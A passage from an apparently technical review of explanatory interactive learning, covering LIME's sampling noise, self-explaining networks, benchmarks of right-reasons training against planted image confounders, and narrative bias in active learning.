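Here $n$ is the number of altered inputs, $\hat\sigma^2/n$ is the estimated variance of the gap, and $Z_\alpha$ is 1.645 for a 5% chance that a repeat run would reverse the order. The factor of 2 accounts for the repeat run's own error. If the gap is too small, the program draws more samples and starts again. For the patch and the border, this rule would require about 43 runs' worth of samples, and four times as many if the gap were half as wide. No number of samples can settle an exact tie, so Zhou and colleagues set a cap. With caps of 10,000 samples for the tumour data and 100,000 for the sepsis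 network, all their runs agreed on the top feature.

The user has to wait while LIME runs repeatedly. If one explanation takes two seconds, 25 take 50 seconds. *BayLIME* (2020) notes that LIME spends most of its running time querying the model, and that reducing the number of queries makes the inconsistency worse. Several computers could share the work because the runs are independent, but CAIPI can't prepare the next explanation in advance because it retrains the model after every answer.

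A less demanding fix is to use the same random seed each time, one of the options in *Explainability Fact Sheets*. This makes the display repeatable but no more accurate. With 36% of seeds, the border would rank first on every run. Another group avoided random samples by using only existing training examples. *OptiLIME* (2020) accepts that this is stable but warns that it may describe the model badly where training examples are scarce. Schramowski and colleagues replaced LIME with Grad-CAM, which involves no sampling. None of these choices guarantees faithfulness, since a heat map that always highlighted the centre of the picture would be perfectly stable even if the model relied on other parts.

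### How the noise reaches the model

Suppose the model in the example computes the score $f=1.2x_1+1.0x_2$, where $x_1$ is 1 with a patch and −1 without, and $x_2$ is 1 for a regular border and −1 for an irregular one. The next photograph shows a benign lesion with a patch and a regular border. The model correctly predicts "benign" with a probability of 0.90, and LIME displays the feature it ranks highest.

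If that feature is the patch, the doctor marks it as irrelevant. The program then adds the photograph to the training data, along with a copy that has the same label but no patch. The model's probability for "benign" on the copy is 0.45. Under the logistic loss, in multiples of the step size, the photograph raises the patch's weight by 0.10 and the copy lowers it by 0.55, for a net change of −0.45.

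If the top feature is the border, the doctor sees a sound reason and marks nothing. The program adds only the photograph, which raises the patch's weight by 0.10. The model, the photograph and the doctor's opinion are the same in both cases, but the updates change the patch's weight in opposite directions because LIME drew different samples.

On average, the patch's weight changes by $0.64\times(-0.45)+0.36\times 0.10\approx -0.25$ per photograph, a little over half the change with a noiseless display. In this example, the noise makes the correction slower and more erratic, but would reverse it only if the patch ranked first in fewer than about 18% of runs. The right-reasons loss has a similar weakness. When the border ranks first, the user does not mark the patch, so it incurs no penalty, and the ordinary part of the loss still raises the patch's weight by 0.10.

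Noise could do more harm in a system that let users say how much a feature should count. Suppose the doctor thinks the border should have a score of 0.25, and the model already gives it that score. Because of the noise, half of the displays will show a higher number and half a lower one. A doctor who responds to each display will lower the weight after the high numbers and raise it after the low ones, disturbing a model that needed no correction.

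Some of this is easy to avoid. If the display shows both features, the doctor can mark the patch whichever is listed first. The instability then matters mainly for features near the list's cut-off. Teso and Kersting also suggest giving less weight to counterexamples when corrections may be noisy, as with inexpert users. A program that has run LIME several times could likewise give less weight to counterexamples where the runs disagreed.

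### Why the user cannot tell what changed

A highlight can move between rounds for reasons other than sampling noise. The correction may have worked, so that the model relies less on the patch. Training may also be unstable. Two networks that start from different random weights can reach the same accuracy while relying on different features, and a heavy penalty switched on partway through can disturb training. LIME's settings also affect the highlight, and *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) examines them separately from sampling variance.

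A developer can tell these causes apart. Running LIME again on a saved copy of the model shows the sampling noise, because nothing else has changed. To measure how much the training varies, the developer can retrain several times on the same data and average many LIME runs for each model. A shift larger than both probably comes from the correction.

The user usually sees one display per round and can do none of this. Suppose a correction lowers the patch's true score from 0.30 to 0.20, and the doctor compares a single run before with a single run after. In 24% of cases the display will show the score going up. If the correction had done nothing, the display would show a drop of 0.10 or more, also in 24% of cases. The doctor might therefore give up on a correction that works or be satisfied with one that failed. In the first case the doctor's sense of control is weaker than it should be, and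 in the second it is stronger. A display with this much noise cannot reliably meet another of the EluciDebug principles that Teso and colleagues list, which is that a system should effectively communicate what its users' feedback does to the model.

A fixed random seed is more useful here. If the program tests the same altered copies of a photograph before and after the correction, the two estimates share much of their error, and most of it cancels in the comparison. But an active learning program normally uses a new photograph each round, so it would have to return to the old one to make this comparison.

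It is unclear whether real users respond in these ways. The stability figures above compare explanations with one another, and it is not clear that anyone has measured how sampling noise affects people who make corrections. The closest evidence is a questionnaire that Teso and Kersting gave to 17 students, who watched a program learn to classify tiny black-and-white pictures over five rounds. The predictions were the same in every version, but in one version the explanations settled on the correct two pixels and in another they never did. In the first version, 65% of the students believed that the program had learned the correct rule, compared with 12% in the second. Unsettled explanations can evidently greatly reduce trust. But the students made no corrections, and the explanations they distrusted never reached the right answer, whereas explanations affected by sampling noise vary around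 an answer that may be right.

### Explanations that are part of the model

Sampling noise disappears if the explanation is part of the model's own computation. A self-explaining neural network produces its answer in the form

$$y = a+\sum_j \pi_j(x)\,h_j(x).$$

Each $h_j(x)$ measures how strongly a learned concept is present in the input $x$, and $\pi_j(x)$ is the network's weight for that concept on that input. The constant $a$ is the same for all inputs. The weights are the attribution, and the network adds up exactly these terms to get its answer. A given network always produces the same weights for the same input, so a highlight can move between rounds only if the network has changed.

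Teso proposed using such networks for explanatory interactive learning in 2019 and provides the code in *CALIMOCHO*. In Teso and colleagues' description, the user adjusts the weights $\pi_j$, and the program turns the adjustments into an extra term in the training loss. This term is a ranking loss, which penalises the model for putting things in the wrong order, and it is meant for partial and possibly imperfect corrections. For example, a doctor could say that the border should outrank the patch without giving a number for either. Because the weights produce the answer, a successful correction changes the model's behaviour as well as its explanation, which a penalty on a separately computed attribution cannot guarantee.

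There is little evidence on how well this works in practice. The repository describes its experiments as preliminary, and it contains commands for plotting the results but no accuracy figures. The experiments use the tiny colour images of Ross and colleagues, on which two rules always give the same answer. *Bandits for Learning to Explain from Explanations* (2021) presents a later method that also trains a self-explaining model on corrected explanations. This method handles examples that arrive one after another instead of choosing them from a pool, and it has mathematical guarantees about learning.

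One objection is that users may not understand the concepts. A doctor who reads that "concept 7" has a weight of 0.4 cannot tell whether that concept should count. Teso and colleagues acknowledge that the 2019 method takes the concepts as given and fixed, which they often are not, and that learned concepts can be incorrect or impossible to interpret. They describe a later framework that first determines whether an error lies in the concepts or the weights, then asks for the matching kind of correction. In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, a student project from a course that Teso taught, Gandini and Genoni found that a self-explaining network failed to give meaningful explanations for handwritten digits, with or without a planted confounder. The project suggests that the problem is real, though its evidence is limited and mostly qualitative.

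Lobet and Chiaromonte (2026), in *Aligned explanations in neural networks*, object that people label learned concepts subjectively and inconsistently. They add that if the concepts were clear, there would be no need for weights that vary with the input. This second point seems too strong, since an irregular border might matter more on one part of the body than on another. Their own design, called PiNets, keeps the varying weights and drops the learned concepts:

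$$y = a+\sum_d \pi_d(x)\,z_d .$$

The $z_d$ are features that the designer chooses, such as pixels. A network of any complexity computes the weights, and the last step multiplies each feature by its weight and sums the results. On image classification, Lobet and Chiaromonte report that PiNets highlighted the relevant pixels as well as Grad-CAM did, with no loss of accuracy. Training on even a few correct attributions improved the explanations, which is encouraging because users' corrections supply similar information. But this comparison with Grad-CAM does not isolate faithfulness, because how well an explanation matches the relevant pixels also depends on whether the model uses the right evidence.

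A built-in explanation can still hide a confounder. Let $z_1$ be the lesion and $z_2$ the patch, each equal to 1 when present. Suppose the network has learned to set $\pi_1(x)$ to 2 when it detects a patch and to 0 when it does not, while $\pi_2(x)$ is always 0. The answer then depends entirely on the patch, but the explanation attributes it entirely to the lesion. Because the explanation is also stable, a doctor would see no reason to correct it. This example supports the warning in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* against simply accepting that inherently interpretable models give more faithful explanations.

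Lobet and Chiaromonte recognise that weights which depend on the input can pick up signals from the context, and one of their checks would catch this case. The check multiplies the input by its attribution and feeds the result back into the network. Here the product keeps the lesion and removes the patch, so the network sets $\pi_1$ to 0 and its output falls from $a+2$ to $a$. A correction loop could run this check on every photograph with one more pass through the network, which takes far less computation than 25 runs of LIME.

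## Simulated corrections checked with several explanation methods

A right-reasons loss trains a network until one explanation method stops highlighting the confounder. A second explanation method that was not used in training can help check whether the network itself has changed. Friedrich and colleagues applied this check to six correction methods in 2022. They simulated the users with a program that supplied a mask marking the exact position of the confounder in each training picture.

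### The 2022 benchmark

Two of the three datasets have planted confounders. DecoyMNIST, by Ross and colleagues, contains handwritten digits with 4 by 4 grey squares in the corners. The shade of the squares indicates the digit in the 60,000 training pictures but not in the 10,000 test pictures. DecoyFMNIST has the same squares on pictures of clothing. The third dataset, ISIC19, has about 21,000 skin photographs, some of which contain the coloured patches. Friedrich and colleagues ran every experiment five times, and the figures below are averages.

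| Method | How training uses the mask | Explanation method |
|---|---|---|
| RRR | Penalises attribution on the confounder | Input gradients |
| RRR-G | Penalises attribution on the confounder | Grad-CAM |
| RBR | Penalises attribution on the confounder | Influence functions, which estimate how a change to a training example would change the model |
| CDEP | Penalises attribution on the confounder | Contextual decomposition, which splits the output into the part due to a marked region and the rest |
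| HINT | Rewards attribution on the relevant region | Grad-CAM |
| CE | Adds counterexamples | LIME, though any would do |

In this study "IG" stands for input gradients. Elsewhere the abbreviation usually means Integrated Gradients, which is a different method.

To compare explanations, Friedrich and colleagues introduced the wrong-reason score, which is the share of the confounder's area that an explanation highlights:

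$$\mathrm{WR}=\frac{\sum_i b_\alpha\bigl(\mathrm{norm}^{+}(e)\bigr)_i\,M_i}{\sum_i M_i}.$$

Here $e$ is the attribution map, and $M_i$ is 1 for pixels in the confounder and 0 elsewhere. The function $\mathrm{norm}^{+}$ sets negative attributions to zero and rescales the rest to between 0 and 1. Then $b_\alpha$ sets pixels above the threshold $\alpha$ to 1 and all others to 0. The threshold can be the average pixel value across all test-set maps. If 5 of the 16 pixels in a grey square exceed the threshold, the score is 31%.

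The score reflects what a user would see more closely than what the model does. A pixel just above the threshold counts as much as the brightest one. Because the maps are rescaled, a map with only tiny attributions can get the same score as a map with large ones.

These are the results on DecoyMNIST, in percent:

| Training | Test accuracy | Wrong-reason score, input gradients | Wrong-reason score, Grad-CAM | Wrong-reason score, LIME |
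|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 78.9 | 23.1 | 38.7 | 59.8 |
| RRR | 98.8 | 0.0 | 13.3 | 32.1 |
| RRR-G | 97.4 | 11.9 | 1.5 | 33.3 |
| RBR | 99.1 | 2.0 | 15.2 | 37.7 |
| CDEP | 97.1 | 15.0 | 27.8 | 37.9 |
| HINT | 96.6 | 11.9 | 46.8 | 53.8 |
| CE | 98.9 | 7.3 | 14.7 | 36.9 |

RRR raised accuracy by 20 points, to the level that the same network reached when trained on digits without squares. The wrong-reason score fell to zero when measured with input gradients, which RRR penalises, but only to about a third of its original value with Grad-CAM and just over half with LIME. With RRR-G, the score fell to almost zero under Grad-CAM and to about half its original value under input gradients. After the same RRR correction, a user with a gradient display would see none of the square highlighted, while a user with a LIME display would see about a third of it highlighted.

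### Does the network still use the square?

The network may still use the square in a way that input gradients no longer reveal, or it may have stopped using the square, in which case the remaining highlights from Grad-CAM and LIME are wrong.

Test accuracy supports the second interpretation. The test squares have random shades, so a network that still relied on the shade would make mistakes. The RRR network made no more mistakes than a network trained on images without squares.

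But an influence affects accuracy only if it is large enough to change an answer. Suppose the digit gives the correct answer a 5-point lead in score, and the square can add or subtract 1 point. The square then affects every score without changing any answer, so a map that highlights it is faithful. On a badly written digit with a lead of only half a point, the same influence could cause a mistake.

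A network that could not have learned the shortcut would show how much highlighting to expect by default. Friedrich and colleagues trained one for the accuracy comparison but give no wrong-reason score for it. Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019) ran a similar test in *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*. Their pictures contained one or two crosses, and a small box in one of the bottom corners indicated the answer. For one network, they scrambled all the pixels outside the crosses during training, which removed the box. This network classified new pictures well even when the box was in the misleading corner, but Integrated Gradients still attributed part of its predictions to the box.

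This result supports the second reading, but a network that has never seen a box may still react to one, perhaps because its edges resemble those of a cross. The attribution would then correctly reflect an influence unrelated to the shortcut. Some of LIME's remaining third could also be noise. When a superpixel has no influence, its LIME coefficient is random and positive about half the time, and the wrong-reason score counts the superpixel in full if its value passes the threshold.

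The results on clothing pictures give more reason to doubt that a low Grad-CAM score indicates an accurate model. RRR-G lowered the score from 34.8 to 4.6, but test accuracy reached only 78.6%, compared with 89.1% for a network trained on pictures without the squares. Training accuracy also fell, to 90.2%, so the penalty may have made the network worse overall.

### Better explanations without better accuracy

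No method improved accuracy on the skin photographs, but explanations did improve. The uncorrected network classified 88.4% of the test photographs correctly, and the corrected networks between 80.3% and 88.4%. With RRR-G, accuracy stayed at 88.4%, while the wrong-reason score fell from 35.2 to 0.9 under Grad-CAM, from 33.2 to 11.9 under input gradients and from 63.6 to 34.7 under LIME.

A user who looked only at the Grad-CAM display would see the bright patch disappear and conclude that the correction had repaired the model. Friedrich and colleagues treat the lower scores as proof that the methods are useful. The drop under Grad-CAM is weak evidence that the network relied less on the patch, since RRR-G trains the network to produce that drop. The drops under the other two explanation methods are better evidence.

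Friedrich and colleagues scored each network on two test sets that had the same malignant photographs, but only one set had benign photographs with patches. The uncorrected network scored 93.0% with patches and 88.4% without, a gap of 4.6 points. After correction with RRR-G, the gap was still 3.9 points. They conclude that the networks still use the patch to some extent. However, Heo and colleagues point out that the photographs with patches are consistently at a smaller scale, which may make them easier to classify even for a model that ignores the patch.

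The network may also have replaced one shortcut with another. After RRR had reduced attention to the patches, Grad-CAM highlighted the dark corners of a photograph, a possible confounder that Friedrich and colleagues had not known about. They had removed photographs with patches from the main test set, but the dark corners remained, so a network that switched from patches to corners could keep its score. They suspected further confounders and left ISIC19 out of their remaining tests. If the corner highlight is faithful, the correction loop also worked well here, since the first correction exposed a second fault that a user could then correct.

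### Meaningless and incomplete corrections

Friedrich and colleagues also varied the quality of the masks. A meaningless mask marked a small rectangle in the middle of the top or bottom rows, where there was no digit or square. An incomplete mask covered half of the correct region, and an empty one marked nothing. The table gives the change in test accuracy on DecoyMNIST, in percentage points, relative to the uncorrected network.

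| Mask | RRR | RRR-G | RBR | CDEP | HINT | CE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | +19.9 | +18.5 | +20.2 | +18.2 | +17.7 | +20.0 |
| Incomplete | +19.6 | +9.5 | +17.2 | +17.9 | +17.7 | +6.7 |
| Meaningless | +3.3 | −4.2 | −22.1 | +17.8 | +4.1 | +0.3 |
| Empty | +1.0 | +1.8 | +1.5 | +3.5 | −0.4 | +0.2 |

The meaningless mask resembles a correction prompted by a false alarm, because it marks something the network does not use. RRR's gain of 3.3 points had a standard deviation of 6.4 across runs, so it is compatible with no effect, which matches the arithmetic for an unused feature. Counterexamples had no effect, although they made the fault worse in the earlier ruler example. In that example, the program copied only photographs that the model had classified correctly, whereas here it copied every picture. The shade matched the digit in all of them, so the copies did not strengthen the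 shortcut.

On the digits, CDEP gained 17.8 points of accuracy from meaningless corrections and 18.2 from correct ones. A person who had made the meaningless corrections would see accuracy jump and could easily credit their own judgement for a gain it did not cause. The empty mask raised accuracy by only 3.5 points, so the penalty worked much better when the mask marked some region, but the choice of region hardly mattered. It mattered more on the clothing pictures, where meaningless masks gained 12.2 points and correct ones 18.4. Friedrich and colleagues presume that CDEP fails this sanity check. CDEP also did badly on Heo and colleagues' digits with a colour block, reaching 14.5% accuracy compared with about 10% for guessing.

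RBR lost 22.1 points on average across five runs, with a standard deviation of 39.6. That spread is consistent with two runs collapsing to chance-level performance while the other three improved. Friedrich and colleagues also suspect a collapse. A user who acted on a false alarm with this method could ruin the model in one run and modestly improve it in the next.

An earlier study, *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA* (Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan, 2020), found that meaningless corrections could work about as well as real ones for HINT. It tested networks that answer questions about pictures. Such networks often guess from the wording of the question, so the researchers used a test set in which the usual guesses are wrong. HINT raised accuracy from 40.1% to 48.2% when people had marked the relevant parts of the pictures, to 48.0% when those marks were inverted, and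 to 48.1% when the marks were random.

Shrestha and colleagues argue that the extra loss made the network fit its training data less closely, and so made it less likely to guess from the wording of the question. Training accuracy had fallen from 84.0% to 73.9%. They then tried a loss that ignored the marks on the pictures and pushed the network to score every answer as zero on 1% of the training data. Test accuracy rose to 48.9%. But on DecoyMNIST, HINT gained far more from correct masks than from meaningless ones. Whether a method depends on the content of the corrections therefore varies with the task. Anyone who reports a gain from corrections should repeat the experiment with meaningless ones.

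The incomplete masks gave more encouraging results for RRR, which did about as well with half of the square marked as with all of it. Counterexamples did much worse, because each altered copy still contained half of the square, which was enough to reveal the answer. If an explanation shows only part of a confounder, a user who marks that part may still succeed with RRR but would benefit much less from counterexamples.

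### Correcting a model that has already learned the shortcut

In the experiments so far, the corrections applied from the start of training. But users usually find faults in a model after it has been trained. Friedrich and colleagues therefore trained networks for 50 passes through the confounded data before switching the corrections on.

All the methods except CDEP and RBR brought test accuracy back up. With RRR, accuracy dropped sharply before recovering, because the penalty was very large when it first took effect. Friedrich and colleagues think that more careful tuning would avoid the drop. Without such tuning, a user who checked the model soon after making a correction would find it worse than before and might withdraw a correction that was about to work. A program could prevent this by keeping the old model in use until training had settled.

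RRR needed only a few dozen masks to overcome the squares, while counterexamples needed considerably more. Someone using counterexamples might therefore correct many pictures before noticing any improvement, even if the explanations were perfectly faithful. Friedrich and colleagues warn that users may trust a model less if it does not take up their feedback directly.

### Training against several explainers at once

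If a correction works most thoroughly on the explanation that training penalises, an obvious remedy is to penalise several at once. Friedrich, Steinmann and Kersting (2023), in *One Explanation Does Not Fit XIL*, added the penalties together:

$$L = L^{\text{pred}}+\sum_i \lambda_i L_i^{\text{xil}} .$$

The first term penalises wrong answers, each $L_i^{\text{xil}}$ penalises attribution on the confounder under one explanation method, and $\lambda_i$ sets its weight. ("XIL" is short for explanatory interactive learning.) They also added Integrated Gradients as a fourth way of checking the result. These are the scores on DecoyMNIST, in percent:

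| Training | Test accuracy | Input gradients | Grad-CAM | Integrated Gradients | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RRR | 98.8 | 0.0 | 13.3 | 0.0 | 32.1 |
| RRR and RRR-G | 98.1 | 0.0 | 3.1 | 2.2 | 29.6 |
| RRR and RBR | 98.9 | 0.0 | 11.8 | 0.0 | 31.0 |
| RRR, RRR-G and RBR | 98.3 | 0.0 | 3.5 | 0.0 | 27.9 |

Adding RRR-G to RRR removed most of what Grad-CAM still showed and hardly changed accuracy. The LIME score stayed close to 30 for every combination of penalties, none of which used LIME.

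The combined penalties also leave fewer independent checks. Once training has penalised both input gradients and Grad-CAM, low scores under those two methods show little more than that the penalties lowered them. Integrated Gradients is too closely related to input gradients to be a separate check, as its score of zero after RRR alone suggests. LIME is the only independent check left, and its scores give little sign that the combinations changed the network's behaviour more than RRR alone had. Accuracy was already close to its maximum, so there may have been little left to change.

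Computing time is another limit. In the 2022 timings, ordinary training on DecoyMNIST took 96 seconds, RRR took 492 and RBR took 1,009. In the 2023 study, Friedrich and colleagues acknowledge the added computing time and note that someone has to balance the weights. They tested the combinations only on the two datasets with planted squares.

### "Ignore this" and "look here"

Most of these methods use corrections that mark what the model should ignore, while HINT uses corrections that mark where it should look. Hagos, Curran and Mac Namee (2022) compared the two kinds of feedback in *Impact of Feedback Type on Explanatory Interactive Learning*, using clothing pictures with planted squares. They used Grad-CAM for both and again took the masks from the dataset. In one version of the pictures, the square was placed in a random corner, and in the other, the corner depended on the class.

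| | No feedback | "Look here" | "Ignore this" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap of explanation and garment, random corner | 0.27 | 0.44 | 0.65 |
| Overlap of explanation and garment, corner set by class | 0.21 | 0.44 | 0.70 |
| Accuracy, random corner | 87.65% | 85.20% | 85.53% |
| Accuracy, corner set by class | 88.00% | 84.50% | 86.21% |

The overlap is a Dice score, which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for none. Both kinds of feedback moved the explanations towards the garment, with "ignore this" having the larger effect, but both slightly lowered accuracy. A user would therefore have seen much more convincing heat maps from a slightly worse model. Hagos and colleagues consider the better explanations worth the loss of accuracy, but this is debatable because the uncorrected networks' explanations hardly touched the squares (the overlap was 0.05 or less), so there was little evidence of a shortcut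 to remove.

Telling the model what to ignore also worked better than telling it where to look in the 2022 benchmark. On DecoyFMNIST, RRR-G, which takes the first kind of feedback, raised accuracy by 20 points, whereas HINT, which takes the second, left it unchanged, although both use Grad-CAM. But telling the model where to look has an advantage when explanations are unreliable. A doctor can outline a lesion without consulting the heat map, so a false alarm or an omission in the map need not distort the outline. To say what the model should ignore, the doctor needs the heat map to show what the model is using, so a misleading map can more easily misdirect this feedback.

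### Recent benchmarks

The newest benchmark includes a direct test of whether a model still uses the shortcut. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel (2026) placed pictures of clothing on photographic backgrounds and added three kinds of shortcut: a coloured patch, a type of background, or a tint over the whole picture. The shortcut matched the class in 50%, 80% or 95% of the training pictures. After training, they showed the model the shortcut without the clothing, for example the patch on a plain background. If the model still predicts the matching class, it must be using the patch.

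The simulations compared penalties on attribution with methods that alter the training pictures. The penalties increased the share of attribution that fell on the garment by up to 14 percentage points on average, but raised accuracy by at most 1.6 points when the shortcut no longer matched the class. Extra training on pictures of the garment alone raised accuracy by up to 4.8 points. It also shifted models away from the shortcut most reliably in the direct test, at least for patches and backgrounds. The gains were smaller for tints, because removing the background does not remove a tint that also covers the garment.

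Dembinsky and colleagues penalised input gradients and then examined the networks with six explanation methods. The improvement carried over to other gradient-based methods, but less consistently to LIME, SHAP and occlusion, which covers parts of the image to measure the effect on the output. This matches the pattern on DecoyMNIST.

Dembinsky and colleagues could compare the change in the explanations with the change in the model in one case, where they combined all their methods on pictures whose patch matched the class 95% of the time. Accuracy rose, the network relied less on the patch, and the heat maps shifted to the garment. But the explanations became less faithful, as measured by a test that alters the most highlighted pixels first and records how soon the prediction changes. Dembinsky and colleagues infer that training shifted the explanations towards the garment more than it shifted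 the model. Before the correction, a map that highlighted the patch could be faithful because the network was using the patch. Afterwards, the map understated how much the network still depended on things other than the garment.

This supports the first reading of the DecoyMNIST results more strongly than recovered accuracy alone does. However, the small gains in accuracy may partly reflect weak penalties. One of the two attribution penalties was often the same size as the ordinary loss but sometimes a hundred times smaller. Dembinsky and colleagues report that stronger settings had little further effect on the explanations, which leaves open whether those settings would have changed the model's behaviour.

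*Explanatory Interactive Machine Learning for Bias Mitigation in Visual Gender Classification* (Satriani, Slijepčević and colleagues, 2026) also reports lower accuracy alongside better explanations. The researchers used masks of the person in 1,830 photographs to simulate corrections to a network that classified people as male or female. Accuracy fell in 20 of the 22 combinations of settings they tried. The combination whose explanations best matched the person's outline raised the overlap between the two from 0.32 to 0.50 and lowered accuracy from 74.6% to 66.1%. The masks included clothing, so an explanation could match the outline perfectly even if the network relied on a stereotype about clothes.

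### What simulated users cannot show

In these benchmarks, the program takes the mask from the dataset, not from the displayed explanation, so replacing every heat map with random noise would not change the corrections. The experiments can therefore show how a training method uses a given correction, but not whether a misleading explanation would lead a person to make a wrong correction.

The meaningless masks come closest to simulating a misled user, but they do it poorly. A false alarm would probably draw the user's attention to something plausible, such as a ruler beside the lesion, and might do so in many photographs. It could also lead the user to mark a valid feature. An empty strip at the edge of a digit has neither of these effects. The simulation also leaves out the possibility that users lose confidence or give up when a correction appears to fail.

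In Teso and Kersting's experiment with tiny colour images, the program simulating the user marked a pixel as irrelevant only if LIME had highlighted it, so the explanation affected the corrections. Repeating the experiment with a deliberately unfaithful explanation would measure how far false alarms and omissions misdirect the learner. However, the program would still be given the correct list of irrelevant pixels, whereas a person might believe the explanation and leave a real fault uncorrected.

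The researchers also had information that a real user would lack. Friedrich and colleagues chose the strength of each penalty by the model's accuracy on test pictures in which the shortcut no longer worked. A user who does not yet know the confounder cannot assemble such a test set. In *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, Delzer and Bender (2026) found that tuning becomes unreliable when the validation data contain very few examples in which the shortcut fails. A real user may therefore get less from a correct mask than these benchmarks suggest, even when the explanation is faithful.

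## How the choice of examples can make a weak model look good

A user can form a false picture of a model even when every explanation they see is faithful. Suppose a clinic's model classifies every skin lesion next to a coloured patch as benign, with near certainty, and classifies all other lesions by their borders, with less certainty. An active learning program selects the photographs with the least certain predictions, so the doctor sees only lesions without patches. The heat maps correctly highlight the border, because the model does use it in those photographs. The doctor approves the maps and never learns that the model relies on patches in other photographs.

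Teso and colleagues warn that explanations can each be faithful and still give a "deceptively optimistic" picture if they do not cover the whole range of the model's behaviour. None of the remedies for unfaithful explanations would help, because rerunning LIME, comparing several explanation methods or altering a highlighted feature would only confirm that the displayed maps are accurate.

### Confident mistakes

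An *unknown unknown* is a mistake that a model makes with high confidence. *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (2016) uses the example of white dogs that an image classifier confidently mislabels. Such mistakes tend to come in groups. Vandenhof and Law (2019), in *Contradict the Machine*, trace them mainly to differences between a model's training data and the cases it is used on, which can make it fail on a whole kind of case.

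Most active learning strategies choose the cases where the model is least certain, so they "look exactly where we don't want to look", as Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost (2011) put it in *Beat the Machine*. Random inspection would eventually find the model's confident mistakes, but it can take a very long time. Their example is a filter for hate speech, which makes up less than 0.1% of web pages. If the filter classifies 95% of both hateful and harmless pages correctly, someone has to inspect about 20,000 pages to find one hateful page that it passed as harmless.

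### Narrative bias

Popordanoska, Kumar and Teso (2020), in *Toward Machine-Guided, Human-Initiated Explanatory Interactive Learning*, described what this does to a user who watches a model learn. The examples, predictions and explanations add up to a story about the model, and the story leaves out the regions where the model is confidently wrong. They named the effect narrative bias. In a second paper, *Machine Guides, Human Supervises* (2020), they gave it a formula:

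$$\mathrm{NB}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}L_t(x_t)-R_T .$$

Here $x_t$ is the example shown in round $t$, and $L_t(x_t)$ is the model's loss on it at that point, for instance 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The true risk $R_T$ is the average loss of the final model over all the cases it might be given.

Suppose that half of the clinic's photographs contain a patch and that 35% of those show a malignant lesion, which the model calls benign. On photographs without a patch, the model is wrong 5% of the time. The true risk is $0.5\times0.35+0.5\times0.05=0.20$. The doctor has seen only photographs without a patch, with an average loss of 0.05, so the narrative bias is $0.05-0.20=-0.15$. The negative value means that the examples make the model's error rate look lower than it is, here by 15 percentage points. A positive value would mean that they make it look higher.

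The formula can miss a misleading display because it averages over all rounds while the model keeps changing. Suppose the model's true error rate stays at 20%, but it gets 35% of the first 50 examples shown wrong and 5% of the next 50. The average shown loss would be 0.20 and the bias zero, but a doctor who judged the model by its recent answers would underestimate its error rate by 15 percentage points. Popordanoska and colleagues acknowledge that the definition is partly a matter of choice. It also covers only predictions, and a version for explanations would require the correct explanation for every example, which most datasets do not include.

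### Red clusters on a blue background

Popordanoska and colleagues designed a dataset to produce the effect. They scattered 941 blue points over a square and placed 100 red points in 25 small clusters on a five-by-five grid. Their model was a support vector machine with a Gaussian kernel, a classifier in which each training example mainly affects predictions for nearby points. After training on about ten examples, it recognised the red clusters that contained a training point and classified everything else as blue.

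The model was least certain at the edges of the clusters it had already found, so uncertainty sampling picked points there. Each answer improved the model where it was already good. After 140 rounds, the queries were still concentrated around a few known clusters, and the model still misclassified the others with high confidence. A variant that also favoured typical points did no better, because the red clusters were no denser than their surroundings.

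The plain error rate would greatly understate this damage. A model that recognised 8 of the 25 clusters would miss about 68 red points, or only 6.5% of all points. But if the red points stood for cancers, the model would miss two thirds of them. Popordanoska and colleagues therefore used the F1 score, averaged over the two colours. For red, it combines precision (the share of the points called red that are red) with recall (the share of the red points that the model finds). A model that always answered "blue" would be right 90% of the time but have an average F1 of only 0.47.

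They then measured narrative bias as the F1 on the queries minus the F1 on a test set. Because a higher F1 is better, the sign is the opposite of the formula's, and a positive number means overselling.

| How the examples were chosen | Test F1 | Query F1 minus test F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty sampling | 0.52 | +0.34 |
| Uncertainty and typicality | 0.55 | +0.30 |
| User supplies each colour in turn, without seeing the model's behaviour | 0.47 | +0.06 |
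| User looks for mistakes with the help of rules | 0.70 | −0.69 |

With uncertainty sampling, a model hardly better than one that always answers "blue" appeared to have an F1 of about 0.86. Some of the gap between that score and its test score may come from the measure itself. Each round had one query, and the F1 of a single answer is 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, so averaging over rounds would give accuracy. On random queries, a model that always answered "blue" would then score 0.90, against 0.47 on the test set, and would seem oversold by 0.43 without any selection of examples. Popordanoska and colleagues also report overselling with random queries, which a fair sample should not cause. The positions of the queries are therefore better evidence of a flattering selection than the figure of 0.34.

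The −0.69 in the bottom row also needs careful interpretation. In that condition the user submits cases that the model gets wrong, so the query score is close to zero by design and the bias is roughly the negative of the test F1. Someone who judged the model by those examples alone would badly underrate it. Popordanoska and colleagues note that the user also sees a summary of the whole model, and they take the low figure to mean only that the summary helps in finding serious mistakes.

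### The tests on real data

On 15 public datasets, including medical records and credit applications, uncertainty sampling mostly made the model look worse than it was. The bias was negative on 12 datasets, reaching −0.31, and the largest positive value was 0.08. This is expected when there are no large regions of confident mistakes, because models tend to do badly on cases they are unsure about.

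Popordanoska and colleagues then created such regions by dividing each dataset into 100 clusters and reversing the labels in ten of them. They gave the reversed examples 25 times the normal weight to represent serious errors. On all 15 datasets, uncertainty sampling now made the model look better than it was, by 0.32 to 9.92. Two F1 scores cannot differ by more than 1, so the larger figures presumably include the extra weight, and only their sign is easy to interpret.

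These results show that the choice of examples can make a weak model look good, but they suggest that it usually does not. An ordinary dataset would not have reversed labels in one cluster out of ten. However, a confounder could create a similar region naturally, because it makes a model confident in the cases where the model relies on the wrong feature.

### Letting the user look for counterexamples

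The remedy that Popordanoska and colleagues propose is explanatory guided learning. It hands the choice of examples to the user and provides a summary of the model's behaviour to help with the search. One round runs as follows:

1. The program trains the model $h$ on the examples collected so far.
2. It fits a small set of rules $g$ that gives the same answers as $h$ as often as possible.
3. It displays the rules, together with the cases that each one covers.
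4. The user looks for a case where a rule gives the wrong answer, and submits it with the correct label.
5. The program adds the case to the training data.

At the second step, the program chooses the rules that minimise

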